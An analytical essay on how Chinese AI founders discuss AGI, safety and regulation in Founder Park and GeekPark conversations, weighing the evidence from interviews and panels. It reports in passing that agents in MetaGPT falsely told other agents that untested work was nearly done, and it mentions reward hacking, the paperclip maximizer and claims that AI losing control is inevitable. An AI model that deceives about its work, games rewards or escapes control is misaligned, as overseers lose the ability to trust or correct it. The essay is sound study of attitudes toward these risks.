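# What Founder Park's record shows about Chinese AI founders' views on AGI and safety

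## Founder Park and what its transcripts can show

Founder Park is a Chinese community and media channel for founders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies. GeekPark, a Beijing company that works in technology media, events and early-stage investment, created and runs it. Founder Park publishes long interviews on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app, and holds conferences and workshops where founders and investors talk to one another. These conversations interest readers outside China because there are few other places where Chinese founders speak at length about their work, sometimes including artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its dangers.

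The record consists of conversations that Founder Park or GeekPark published or hosted, plus panels that GeekPark's founder, Zhang Peng, moderated for other organisations. It was not designed as a survey of opinion on AI risk. Founder Park holds its conversations to help founders build companies, and conclusions from what founders say there or leave unsaid have to allow for that aim.

### The community and its parent company

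In *Agent Builders Meetup*, its invitation to an April 2026 gathering in San Francisco, Founder Park says its community has more than 40,000 "AI builders and aspiring entrepreneurs" in China and abroad, but does not explain what counts as membership. Besides its WeChat account, it offers workshops for founders, a marketplace where young companies can find their first users, and programmes for expanding overseas.

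Much of Founder Park's recent activity outside China is aimed at founders who move between China and California. It held a house party in San Jose for Chinese founders attending GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, and a *Founders & Builders Meetup* around Google's developer conference. Both invitations describe a mix of Chinese founders from China and from the Bay Area. The gatherings are small. The event pages list 44 guests for the first, 38 for the second and 31 for the April meetup.

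Zhang Peng came to AI from business journalism. A short World Economic Forum biography describes him as a founder and president who studied how companies such as Microsoft, Apple, Baidu and Sina developed, and who has advised internet companies as a guest consultant. Someone with that background will tend to ask how a company found its product or why it changed direction.

A second Zhang Peng, whose name has the same Chinese characters (张鹏), is chief executive of Zhipu, a Beijing company that trains its own large language models. The two are easy to confuse in translation because both appear at Chinese AI conferences and talk about AGI. Zhang Peng of GeekPark usually asks the questions, so a reader who confuses the two could mistake an interviewer's question for the view of a leading Chinese developer.

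### AGI Playground and the Innovation Festival

Founder Park's main event is AGI Playground, an annual conference it started in Beijing in 2023. According to *AGI Playground 2026 @Singapore*, a listing on the tourism site Visit Singapore, the conference ran in Beijing for three consecutive years and drew more than 1,500 people each time. The attendance figure comes from the organiser. The same listing announced the first edition abroad, at Gardens by the Bay in Singapore on 3 and 4 August 2026, with 400 to 500 seats.

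On 24 August Founder Park published *今年 AGI 大会上，这 10 个创业团队最受关注* (2026) ("The ten start-up teams that drew the most attention at this year's AGI conference"), an account of a session at AGI Playground 2026. Ten teams each had fifteen minutes to present their work and then took questions from judges. The teams worked on software agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), infrastructure for those agents, robotics, hardware and AI-made media.

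The advance publicity gives a fair idea of who joined the founders at the conference. A week before the opening, GeekPark's *全议程来了！* (2026) ("The full agenda is here!") advertised Jing Kun of the agent company Genspark, Liu Jingkang of the camera maker Insta360, OpenAI, AMI Labs and more than fifty investment firms. *Vocalbeats.AI Joins AGI Playground Singapore as Strategic Partner* (2026), from an audio company that sponsored the event, named the two themes as "Go Action", about agents that solve practical problems, and "Go Physical", about robots and devices. Although the conference has AGI in its name, both themes are practical and neither concerns general intelligence as such. A speaker could still raise it under either.

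The Innovation Festival is GeekPark's own annual conference, most recently held in December 2025. It covers the technology industry broadly, so AI founders share the stage with people who make cars or consumer electronics. Speakers there address a general technology audience, while those at AGI Playground address other founders and potential investors.

### Why some questions come up and others do not

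GeekPark reports on start-ups and also invests in them at an early stage. Because it may want a share in a founder's company, its interviewers have a reason to keep the conversation friendly and to bring out what makes the company attractive. This does not prove that any particular interviewer held back, and trade journalists everywhere depend on access to the people they cover. But these interviewers are less likely than a regulator or a hostile reporter to press a founder on harms.

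Founder Park is quite open about its commercial relationship with the companies it covers. In the introduction to its article on the ten start-ups, it invites other AI teams to get in touch and offers to help them reach early users through its product market, community groups and editorial coverage. Investors also help stage its events. Llama Ventures, a venture capital firm that helps Chinese founders enter the American market, was one of the co-hosts of Founder Park's party at GTC.

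The audience probably matters even more than the investments, because founders come to learn things they can use. The invitation to the April meetup proposed discussing what is broken in today's agents, what protects a company from competitors, what matters beyond the model, and how the American and Chinese technology stacks are diverging. For the evening around Google's conference, Founder Park proposed product roadmaps and market advantages. Topics for the GTC party included agents, infrastructure, and taking research to market. None of the three invitations lists safety or regulation as a topic. The closest topic is "evals" (evaluations), which are tests of how a model or agent behaves. At a meetup for people who build agents, these tests are mostly for checking whether the product works.

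*中国 AI 投资人* ("China's AI investors"), a much longer document, shows the same preference. Founder Park compiled it from interviews with more than ten investment firms in the spring of 2025, and it includes named investors from ten firms. Its stated purpose was to give AI founders ideas they could use. The table of contents has 25 headings, 19 of them questions. The topics include what founders can learn from Manus, a general-purpose agent with Chinese founders that had just become famous; what the model company DeepSeek had changed; whether annual recurring revenue is a useful measure for a start-up; why companies keep getting AI companion toys wrong; and what an early-stage founder should do in the next six months. No heading mentions safety or regulation, though investors may have discussed them under other headings.

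Founder Park also writes as a participant in the industry. In the introduction to its investor interviews, the editors say that nobody now dares to call Chinese models hopeless. They also say Manus had proved that applications are the home ground of Chinese companies, a claim people used to make a little nervously. This is mild advocacy, and founders who read it can tell what kind of conversation to expect.

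That remark about applications points to a division that affects the whole record. Model companies train their own large models, while application companies build products on models that other firms often trained. One investor told Founder Park that models are not suited to venture capital, since DeepSeek had already taught everyone how to make them. If investors generally think so, a community that introduces founders to investors will contain many more application companies than model companies. The founder of an application company has less reason to discuss how a powerful model should be trained or restrained, because another firm usually trains it. The two groups are not always distinct. Pascal Hu, a co-founder of EigenFlux, one of the ten start-ups at AGI Playground, used to run large-model training at the model company MiniMax and now builds a network through which agents exchange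 information.

### Three kinds of evidence

Founder Park's own publications are the easiest part of the record to read at length, for anyone who reads Chinese. The portal NetEase, which carries copies, lists a reading time of 93 minutes for the investor interviews and 31 minutes for the account of the ten start-ups. Despite their length, they are not transcripts. The editors of the investor interviews explain that they wrote up only the conversations they could make public. They then rearranged the answers by topic, so investors who spoke separately seem to answer one another. They also posted each investor's interview in an online library, where a careful reader can recover the original order of the discussion.

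The account of the start-up pitches is further from what people said in the room. The entry for Tap8, a platform that generates interactive video, is a continuous first-person statement under headings that Founder Park supplied, and it includes none of the judges' questions. In it, Tap8 describes a technique it calls "visual recursive self-improvement," in which a coding agent reads feedback on the videos, the company uses that feedback in further training, and the model gets better every week. In writing on AI risk, recursive self-improvement means AI systems that build ever more capable successors, possibly faster than people can supervise them. Founder Park's summary doesn't show whether a judge asked Tap8 about the connection or whether anyone in the room thought of it.

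Meetups and closed-door sessions leave almost nothing to read. For example, Global Ready Community, a network of entrepreneurs linked to GeekPark, hosted *Salon with Founder of Xiaohongshu & BAAI & GeekPark*. It invited the founder of Xiaohongshu, a large Chinese social media company, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, to a private discussion in Los Altos, California. Thirteen people attended. The title advertised "non-consensus" views. Outside readers would like to hear such views, but people are more likely to voice them when nobody publishes a transcript. The public record cannot show whether founders sound more or less worried about AI in private.

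GeekPark's programmes, including the stage conversations at the Innovation Festival, go through a similar process. GeekPark chooses the guests, its staff usually ask the questions, and its editors prepare the articles that follow. Speakers on a public stage also know that customers and officials may be listening. Edited versions of individual sessions are available in Chinese, but English readers mostly depend on excerpts and the organiser's summaries, which tend to include the memorable line and omit the question that prompted it.

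When Zhang Peng moderates for another host, as he did at a 2024 roundtable at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference, GeekPark does not control the published version. Several outlets may report the same discussion, so a reader can compare the texts to see what one of them cut. These panels also include the heads of model companies, whose views on AGI matter most. But several speakers share a short session, and each gets only a few minutes on any subject. The host also has its own interests, since Alibaba Cloud sells computing power to companies like those on stage.

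Complete English transcripts of this material are scarce. An edited text is good evidence that a founder was willing to make a view public, but weaker evidence of the founder's exact words. It is weaker still as evidence that the founder didn't say something, because an editor may have removed it. The dates on copies can also mislead. NetEase's copy of the investor interviews is dated 28 September 2026, but Founder Park first published them on 6 May 2025. A reader who relied on the later date would mistake opinions formed in the first months after DeepSeek's breakthrough for opinions about the much stronger models of late 2026.

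### Four terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. The Chinese word is duiqi (对齐), which employees of Chinese technology companies also use for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. A search for the word therefore returns many passages unrelated to AI safety.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a mass scale. People might misuse a system, for instance to make a weapon, or lose control of it. The term does not cover fraud, copyright disputes or unreliable products.

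Anquan (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". A founder who uses the word may mean that a model should not escape human control, that hackers should not steal customers' data, or that a chatbot should not produce text the authorities forbid. A translator has to choose one English word, and "AI safety" can make a remark about data protection sound like one about catastrophe. The surrounding sentences usually make the meaning clear, but where an editor has cut them, it may stay uncertain.

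AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Speakers in the record use the term in several senses, and Founder Park itself uses it loosely. It says it serves entrepreneurs in "today's AGI era", using AGI as a name for the present period in technology without addressing whether anyone has built such a system.

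## What the founders mean by AGI

Chinese founders use the term AGI in at least four ways. It can mean a series of capability levels for AI systems, a research goal, a reason to raise money and buy chips, or the AI business in general, as in Founder Park's "AGI era". Speakers sometimes switch between these meanings within one conversation, so someone who mentions AGI is not necessarily stating a belief about the future.

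The fullest discussion of AGI in the record is the Apsara roundtable that Zhang Peng of GeekPark moderated for Alibaba Cloud in September 2024. Later statements by heads of Chinese model companies come mostly from outside the record, including a summit in Beijing, a few interviews, and DeepSeek's talks with investors. Together these sources cover about ten speakers, nearly all from model companies. The application founders who fill most of Founder Park's events hardly appear in them.

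### The Apsara roundtable

OpenAI had released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, a week earlier. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, gave a keynote before the panel. According to the text Geopolitechs (2024) published, he said AI had developed faster over the past 22 months than in any earlier period, but the AGI transformation was still in its early stages. Zhang Peng opened the panel by proposing to break down Wu's conclusions and look at what models had achieved.

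Geopolitechs published an English transcript as *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups*. Despite the title, it has three guests and a moderator. The guests are Jiang Daxin, founder of the model company StepFun; Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot; and Zhu Jun, a professor and chief scientist of Shengshu AI, which makes video-generation models.

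Zhang first asked whether AGI development had sped up or slowed down over the previous 18 months, using "AGI" to mean little more than large models. All three guests said it had sped up and pointed to new products and better scores, but none estimated how far away general intelligence was. Zhang later asked how AGI was evolving in "other areas", by which he meant robots and self-driving cars. His questions alone would suggest that AGI is a commercial label, but his guests used the term more specifically.

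Jiang said his company had always divided the path to AGI into three phases: simulating the world, exploring it and summarising it. To simulate the world, a model has to represent images and sound as well as text, and Jiang's example was GPT-4o, which combines them in one system. To explore it, a model has to act. His example was version 12 of Tesla's driving software, in which a single model turns sensor input directly into control of the car. Summarising requires slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call System 2 thinking, and Jiang said o1 was the first language model to show it. All three examples date from the same year, so the phases overlap. The scheme is useful for planning research, but it cannot be used to judge whether a particular system is AGI, because Jiang did not say when the last phase would be complete.

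Zhu used a ladder with five levels:

- L1: chatbots, such as ChatGPT
- L2: systems that reason through complex problems
- L3: agents that interact with the physical world and change it
- L4: innovators that discover new knowledge
- L5: organisers that coordinate whole systems efficiently

OpenAI had shown its staff a nearly identical scale two months earlier. Zhu added that a system can reach a level in narrow tasks before reaching it in general, and judged that o1 had reached L2 in some tasks. Each level is defined by what a system can do, so an observer can check a forecast against it, but counting success in narrow tasks makes every level easier to claim.

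Yang did not define AGI, but he said the last major problem on the road to it was probably what the transcript renders as "open reinforcement learning". He wanted systems that could work with users in real environments, planning and finishing tasks on their own. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and rewarding good results. Earlier in the session, Zhu had explained why it is hard to extend beyond areas like theorem proving and programming, where a developer can easily say what counts as success. In driving or creative work the standard is ambiguous, and rewarding each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer requires experts to label the steps.

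This was the boldest claim of the session because it treats AGI as a research problem with an end in sight. Zhang asked whether to expect breakthroughs within 18 months, and Yang answered, "Absolutely." Zhang did not ask what would happen once someone solved the problem, or whether the result would be safe.

### How the 18-month forecasts turned out

Zhang put the same question about the next 18 months to all three guests. That period ended in March 2026.

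The translator slightly overstates Zhu's forecast in the introduction, writing that Zhu believes an L4 breakthrough could happen within 18 months. In the transcript, Zhu called L4 breakthroughs likely but noted that the relevant capabilities were still scattered. Zhu ended the answer more modestly, expecting significant advances at L3 at least and perhaps early signs of L4. Zhu also expected AI to move from assisting people to working by itself in certain settings.

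Judged by that final version, Zhu was right about software. Some of the evidence comes from AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and the model company Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said that Claude had written 95% of the code for the Claude project. By then, Moonshot's K2 model could carry out 200 to 300 steps of tool use. There were also early signs of L4. In May 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, had found a new, more efficient way to multiply certain matrices. The case is weaker for robots, since Zhu's L3 requires agents to act in the physical world. At the same summit, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that most agents were still stuck in digital environments, according to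 Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026).

Yang was right that research would move toward learning from real tasks, but he overestimated how much this would solve. At AGI-Next, Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said users had found that Zhipu's GLM-4.5 could not build a working copy of *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single prompt. Zhipu then collected a large number of programming environments and trained the model in them with reinforcement learning. This is the kind of learning Yang had in mind, although rewards are easiest to define in programming. By January 2026, Tang and others were naming memory and continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training, as major problems still to solve.

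Jiang described hopes more than predictions, and they were about half fulfilled. Jiang hoped that reinforcement learning would generalise further, which it did in coding and tool use. Jiang also hoped for a single model that could both understand and generate visual material, including long videos, and might one day serve as a robot's brain. General models began producing images during 2025, but in January 2026 Tang still counted unified perception among the abilities that models lacked. Both Jiang and Zhu expected more progress from world models, which represent how an environment behaves, than occurred in the 18 months.

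### How the views have moved

Yang's views are the easiest to follow over time because there is also an interview with him from seven months before the roundtable. The Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn released it in February 2024, and ChinaTalk published an English version as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. Yang divided AGI technology into three levels. The bottom level is the familiar practice of training ever larger models to predict the next token, or piece of text. The middle level has two unsolved problems: how to represent everything in one general format, and how to keep improving when human data runs out. Yang compared a model to a box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation would have to unplug the data cable. The top level includes abilities such as long context, planning and the work of agents, which depend on the middle level.

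By September 2024 Yang had shifted focus to reinforcement learning. Yang's AGI-Next talk in January 2026 was mostly about getting more out of each training token and handling longer contexts, which Yang thought would produce stronger agents. The preferred method had changed, but the goal was still AGI. At AGI-Next Yang also gave a reason for continuing, quoting a conversation with Kimi: giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and fear must not stop progress.

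Tang was more sober, treating AGI as a research goal that a company has to reach on a budget. Tang said AGI requires long investment and does not reward people who want results the next day. Tang also warned that China's success with open-source models had not closed the gap with the United States. In ChinaTalk's translation, Tang says the gap "might still be widening", while in Geopolitechs' version Tang says it may not have narrowed. Tang's answer was to measure how much intelligence a developer gains for each unit of resources, a ratio Tang called "Intelligence Efficiency". Tang called brute-force scaling the dumbest way to raise the upper limit of intelligence.

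Others at model companies define the term by what a system does for its users. Lin said "true AGI" means solving the rare problems that nobody else has worked out, and credited the idea behind this to a co-founder of the agent company Manus. A speaker from a model company said at Fudan University's Shanghai Forum that the company had defined AGI as a kind of agent since its first day. An application founder could accept either definition without taking a position on superhuman intelligence.

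The most detailed recent account comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (May 2026) reported that Liang had told investors AGI research would come before commercialisation. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) likewise reports that he pledged in at least one investor meeting to pursue AGI and keep releasing open-source models. These reports independently support his general commitment to AGI, but his detailed roadmap depends on a leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting, which began to circulate in July and which Bloomberg has not verified.

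ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* takes the transcript as genuine and describes that roadmap. Liang calls AGI the company's main quest and places chain-of-thought reasoning and agents on the way to it. The next obstacle is that today's models depend on labelled data supplied by people. Liang wants models that keep acquiring knowledge by themselves, though nobody at DeepSeek yet knows how to build one. Liang expects such systems to help develop their own successors and then to solve robotics. In the circulated text, Liang's working test of AGI is whether it can help produce the next version of the model, even without a body. Liang describes this recursive self-improvement as a gradual acceleration with no sudden break.

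Zhipu's chief executive, the other Zhang Peng, has remarked that the main obstacle to AGI keeps changing. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he recalls that many people once thought better algorithms could lead straight to AGI, and that as models grew they began to worry about running out of data. Yang's "last major problem" of 2024 has also been replaced as the main obstacle, and continual learning, which Liang emphasizes, may be too.

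### AGI as a reason to spend

Speakers at Apsara also used AGI to justify spending on computing. Jiang distinguished building products from building base models for AGI, and said the latter requires enormous sums. Jiang argued that a company whose end goal is AGI has to keep going whatever the cost. StepFun's staff joked that without GPUs, the chips used to train models, there is no love, and that with them love becomes expensive. The host, Alibaba Cloud, had a similar message. TMTPost's *We Remain in Early Stage of AGI Transformation* (2024) reports that Wu paired the claim about AGI with a promise of unprecedented investment in AI research and infrastructure. Alibaba Cloud sells computing power, so it gains if its customers also believe that AGI is coming.

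Yang has been unusually frank about the link between AGI talk and fundraising. Overseas Unicorn asked whether a model company should present itself as pursuing AGI or as building a hugely popular app. Yang replied that how a company tells its story depends on what investors think, but added that Moonshot treated AGI and products as two goals, neither merely a means to the other, and that a company neglecting its users might never reach AGI.

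Liang's statements are harder to dismiss as a sales pitch, even though they were made while Liang was raising money. According to Momentum Works (2026), Liang personally supplied 40% of DeepSeek's first outside funding round of 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion). A founder who only wanted other people's money would not need to invest that much. ChinaTalk also treats the size of Liang's investment as a sign of real conviction. The investment doesn't show that the roadmap is right, and the money will also buy chips that could earn a commercial return if AGI never arrives.

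### Is AGI mostly a buzzword?

Some observers think AGI is mostly a buzzword in China, and this is largely true of how hosts and organisers use the term. Founder Park named its conference after AGI but filled it with agents and devices, and Zhang Peng's questions at Apsara would mean the same if "large models" replaced "AGI".

The heads of the model companies disagree about what AGI requires. Jiang wanted a world model that could guide robots, and Zhu listed world models among the advances to expect. Liang considers world models irrelevant to the current stage of research and would leave robots until AI can help build them. Yang thought reinforcement learning was probably the last big problem, while Liang sees continual learning as the next one. These disagreements affect what a company builds and which researchers it hires. Some founders also committed to this work before it became fashionable.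 Tang's laboratory was doing well internationally in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, two other branches of AI, when it suspended both in 2019 to work on large models.

These statements cover only a handful of model companies. It is still unclear whether the much larger number of application founders around Founder Park expect general intelligence. A founder who sells an office agent may speak of the AGI era without expecting it, or may expect it but have no reason to mention it in a product talk.

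### The "faith gap" with Silicon Valley

A related claim is that a "faith gap" separates the two industries: people in Silicon Valley believe that AGI is coming and will change everything, while Chinese founders see a technology to commercialise. Yao, who has worked in both places, gives this claim some support. In a conversation that Huanqiu reported in June 2026, Yao said many people in Silicon Valley think everyone will be out of work in two years, and want to make their money quickly and retire. Yao thought AI was only beginning, much like the personal computer in the 1970s. But Yao was answering criticism that Tencent, Yao's employer, moves too slowly on AI, and so had good reason to say that AI is at an early stage.

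Even so, Yao did not reject AGI. Yao said the aim was to build a long-term organisation in China based on AGI, with a balance between foundation models, products and frontier research. In the English version from the Sinica Podcast, Yao says Tencent was attractive because it had so many good problems and products to work on. ChinaTalk observes that Liang, too, does not sound like someone racing against time, and adds that a follower has an interest in a longer race. The difference in these examples is mainly urgency. Yang's statements do not fit that pattern, since in 2024 Yang thought only one major problem probably remained.

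Chinese companies might also look less devoted to AGI for more ordinary reasons. At AGI-Next, Lin estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. American companies could put a great deal of theirs into next-generation research, while Alibaba's team used most of its own to meet existing commitments. Yao thought that Chinese researchers preferred problems already shown to be solvable, and attributed this to the economy and the business environment as well as to culture. A laboratory in that position will spend most of its time on products and known methods, even if its leaders believe in AGI as firmly as their American counterparts do.

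## Where safety, alignment and regulation appear, and what their absence means

We might expect someone who thinks AGI is coming to talk about its dangers. To check whether founders in the record do, we can look for the same seven topics in conversations with full English transcripts. These include the Apsara roundtable and GeekPark's *AI Agent, Destined to Explode?!* (2025), a two-hour WeChat live broadcast from 13 March 2025, a week after Manus launched. Its guest was Li Bojie, chief scientist of Pine AI, an application company that builds voice agents. Li had previously worked at Huawei on the networks that connect large clusters of AI chips.

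| Topic | Apsara roundtable, September 2024 | GeekPark broadcast, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Absent | Li describes an AI that eliminates humans |
| Alignment | Absent by name; Zhu Jun discusses how to reward open-ended work | Absent by name; Li mentions reward hacking and agents that deceive one another |
| Misuse | Absent | One anecdote about users provoking offensive output |
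| Privacy | Absent | Several passages, mostly about product design |
| Reliability | Hallucination and consistency in generated video | Throughout |
| Jobs | Only as gains in productivity | A joke about interns and a short exchange about programmers |
| Regulation | Absent | Absent, apart from American limits on chip exports |

Two conversations are a very small sample. Still, they are enough to disprove the claim that catastrophic risk never comes up.

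### Safety questions as engineering questions

In Geopolitechs' text of the roundtable, the word "alignment" occurs once, when Zhu says that video models had become consistent in time and space. He also promises a more "controllable" video model by the end of the year, meaning one that lets a user tell a continuous story in which characters and objects stay the same. Yang Zhilin mentions hallucination, in which a model fluently states false things, as a risk to performance that needs research.

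Zhu's point about reward models for driving and creative work comes closest to alignment. Zhu treated the lack of a clear standard as a technical obstacle. Nobody on the panel mentioned that it also worries alignment researchers, because a system trained on a poor standard may become very good at pursuing the wrong thing.

Zhang Peng did not ask about safety, alignment or regulation either. He asked about progress, computing power, data, products, the numbers investors should look at and the guests' plans for the rest of the year. He also asked Yang whether uncertainty about the new methods was good or bad for an entrepreneur. Yang called it a great opportunity, and Zhang agreed that uncertain paths give start-ups an edge. When Yang said that AI now outperformed many professional programmers, no one asked how this would affect them.

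### What Li Bojie said about control

Li raised catastrophic risk unprompted while describing CAMEL AI, a project that simulates a society of agents. The project reminded him of the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which a very intelligent machine whose only purpose is to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources, removes humans as obstacles and then turns the rest of the universe into paperclips. Li asked how to ensure that future AI would produce diverse kinds of intelligence instead. He suggested studying simulated societies in which incentives and competition let each agent find a niche without eliminating the others.

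The idea is only a sketch. Competition might stop one agent from dominating the rest, but it would not necessarily protect humans, who could be the weakest competitors. Li moved straight on to coding agents, and the subject did not come up again. The host said newcomers might find all this confusing and asked whether agents were simply becoming more flexible.

Earlier in the broadcast, Li had repeated a mentor's observation from Microsoft Research Asia that aliens in science fiction are stronger than humans but oddly stupid, because people struggle to imagine anything ten times smarter than themselves. Li said such a being might find all human strategies trivial. He used this to support Manus's slogan, "Less Structure, More Intelligence", which he took to mean that developers should not impose human ways of thinking on AI. The host replied with *The Three-Body Problem*, a Chinese novel whose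 aliens cannot recognise lies, and Li said that a reasoning model could recognise them. Someone worried about losing control of AI could use the mentor's observation to argue for more caution.

Deception came up again when Li described trying MetaGPT, a system in which agents play the roles in a software company. The programmer agents told the product manager agents that a task was almost complete when they had not tested it. Li found this amusing and blamed habits the AI had learned from human companies. Later he listed reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task, among the problems to solve in reinforcement learning. Deception and reward hacking are standard subjects in alignment research, but Li treated them as obstacles to a working product.

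### Privacy and permissions in the same broadcast

Li gave his fullest answer on safeguards when the host asked about the advantages and drawbacks of Manus's virtual machine, a separate computer in the cloud where the agent works, often called a sandbox. Li liked this separation because an agent is an assistant and should not have access to everything private. He pointed out that a human assistant does not come to your home every day. The separation also keeps the user and the agent from interrupting each other's work. He then asked for a better connection to personal data, so that an agent could use the photos and files its user had authorised.

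Li noticed a harder problem in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Under MCP, an outside service can call the model inside a user's agent. If a programmer submits code to GitHub, for example, GitHub might first ask to review it and then call functions on the programmer's computer. Li said this involved many privacy issues, but did not say who should approve such a request or how a user could refuse it.

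Elsewhere he valued access more than limits. He said makers of phones and operating systems have an advantage in building agents because they can reach all of a user's data. When the host asked whether an agent could do everything once the boundaries for its tools were clear or fully integrated, Li talked about connecting more tools and teaching agents to use ordinary web pages. He also looked forward to agents that coordinate with each other to arrange dinners, so the user only has to check the calendar in the evening.

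Li had heard the criticism that AI developers neglect these matters. When explaining why he had left Web3, the blockchain-based part of the technology industry, he recalled an interview in which "Vitalik", evidently Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, said that people in AI care about whether it is useful, not about security and privacy. Li neither disputed this nor objected to it. He concluded that an AI product meant for as many people as possible might have to be built on the ordinary internet.

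### Reliability, jobs and misuse

Reliability took up much more of the evening, since customers notice it at once. The host asked whether users could already hand over complex work and be "hands-off managers". Li thought they couldn't yet, but perhaps could by the end of 2025. For routine tasks he preferred simpler agents with fixed steps, because 99% stability is not as good as 100%. He estimated an 80% chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would finish a coding job by itself, and advised companies to write thorough tests that specify what an AI should and should not do. When Manus's virtual machine broke during one of his trials, the agent asked him to paste in the web page it needed, and Li joked that it was using him as a tool.

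The host suggested that companies might rewrite their old software with AI and find it easier to reduce their programming teams. Li said this was possible, and remembered asking a Huawei executive in early 2023 how AI could help the company most. The executive answered "cutting more interns". Li called this a joke, but it frightened the junior employees in the room. Li then went back to discussing the quality of the code.

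Li's one example of misuse involved a Google keyboard feature that combined two emojis into a third. Some users entered racial material and got very inappropriate results. Li told the story to explain why large companies release agents more cautiously than start-ups. He attributed their caution to public criticism and did not mention any regulator.

GeekPark's Innovation Festival has given some harms more attention, with sessions on AI companionship and on trust in AI doctors. These subjects are also practical, and mainly concern how people will use a product and whether it works. In the public debate over medical AI, an outside critic forced an executive to address the risk to patients, which GeekPark's hosts did not do with Li. Yicai Global's *Renowned Chinese Doctor's Refusal to Integrate AI Into Medical Record System* reports that a technology executive named Wang responded publicly after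 a well-known doctor refused to let AI into a hospital's medical record system. Wang argued that AI reduces missed and mistaken diagnoses, that doctors can learn by checking their work against it, and that good models may even surpass doctors at controlling hallucination.

### How much silence can prove

Few founders bring up safety in Founder Park's conversations. The common argument that few therefore care about it assumes that the conversations are a fair sample of what Chinese founders say, that a long talk about AI would normally reach safety, and that a founder who cared about safety would bring it up. Any of these assumptions could be wrong even if the others are right.

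Part of the problem with the sample is its size. If a share *p* of all talks covers safety, the chance that *n* randomly chosen talks all omit it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If half of all talks covered safety, two random talks would both omit it a quarter of the time. Two talks that omit safety are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 78%. Ruling out a rate as low as 10% would take 29 such talks, because 0.9²⁹ is the first power of 0.9 below 0.05.

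Editing makes this worse. If editors remove every mention of safety from half the conversations that include one, a true rate of 10% becomes 5% in the published texts, and the number of texts with no mention of safety needed rises to 59.

One of the two transcripts in the table mentions catastrophic risk, which is compatible with almost any true rate of such mentions across transcripts, from about 1% to 99%. The two are also not a random sample. A newsletter translated the first, a panel of well-known founders, and the second appears in English on Li's own website.

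Most of the material needed for a larger count is in Chinese. Founder Park's *张鹏对谈王俊煜、李志飞* (2023) ("Zhang Peng talks with Wang Junyu and Li Zhifei"), for instance, dates from April 2023, when ChatGPT had just gained plug-ins that connected it to other services. Its title includes the question of how plug-ins will upend the internet industry. Anyone counting such pieces would have to search the full texts for several words, including anquan, duiqi and shikong (失控, "loss of control"), and then read each passage to see which meaning the speaker intended.

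That title also shows why a long talk about AI might not cover safety. The host usually announces a business or technical question in advance, often about a recent release, such as o1 at Apsara or Manus in Li's broadcast. A founder can spend two hours on that question alone, as founders do in talks about chips or marketing.

### The same people and firms elsewhere

Comparing what people say on different occasions can test the assumption that those who care about safety will speak up. Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and venture partner at Source Code Capital, has argued for more work on AI safety, yet the summary of his talk at GeekPark's December 2025 festival mentions only robotics. In the same month, he told another interviewer that superintelligent AI could bring the first major technological revolution to reduce the number of human jobs (zhangxinyue, 2025, *World Models Are Now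 a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang*). The summary may have left something out, or the festival may have wanted a talk on robots, so it would be a mistake to infer his views from the summary.

DeepSeek is a similar example. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the only one of six invited Hangzhou founders who did not attend the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. He sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, who voiced concerns about AI's impact, as Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reported. The other companies on stage worked in robotics, games, brain–computer interfaces and spatial intelligence, so the session was not a specialist meeting on AI risk. Chen is an employee, not a founder, but DeepSeek had chosen him to represent it.

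A company's actions can be better evidence than its founder's statements. At Apsara in 2024, Yang did not mention misuse. Two years later his company, Moonshot, removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This doesn't show what Yang thought in 2024, because models were much worse at hacking then and the company may have begun to worry only when they improved.

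The most alarming statement comes from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, who told TMTPost in an October 2026 interview that losing control of AI is certain and unavoidable. He joked that companies are now embarrassed to call a model AGI unless they can say it has escaped control or done some hacking, and he described the industry as pressing the accelerator while shouting for the brakes. Zhou sells protection against computer attacks, so he gains if customers are afraid. In the headline, anquan is the "end point" of AI. The word means both "security" and "safety", so it covers both his business and the danger he describes.

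### Why founders might say little

The host's questions best explain why these two transcripts say so little about safety. Zhang Peng never asked about harm, and no one discussed it as such. When GeekPark asked about the virtual machine, Li talked about privacy, and when it then asked about programming teams, Li talked about jobs. In the paperclip passage, a guest went further without being asked, but the conversation quickly moved on when the host did not follow up.

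Commercial pressure probably matters too, though it can lead founders to talk about risk either less or more. A founder looking for customers or investors has little reason to dwell on failures, and GeekPark is itself an investor. Li criticized Manus, which was not his product, more freely than he discussed what could go wrong with Pine AI's phone calls. Zhou, by contrast, has a commercial interest in talking about danger.

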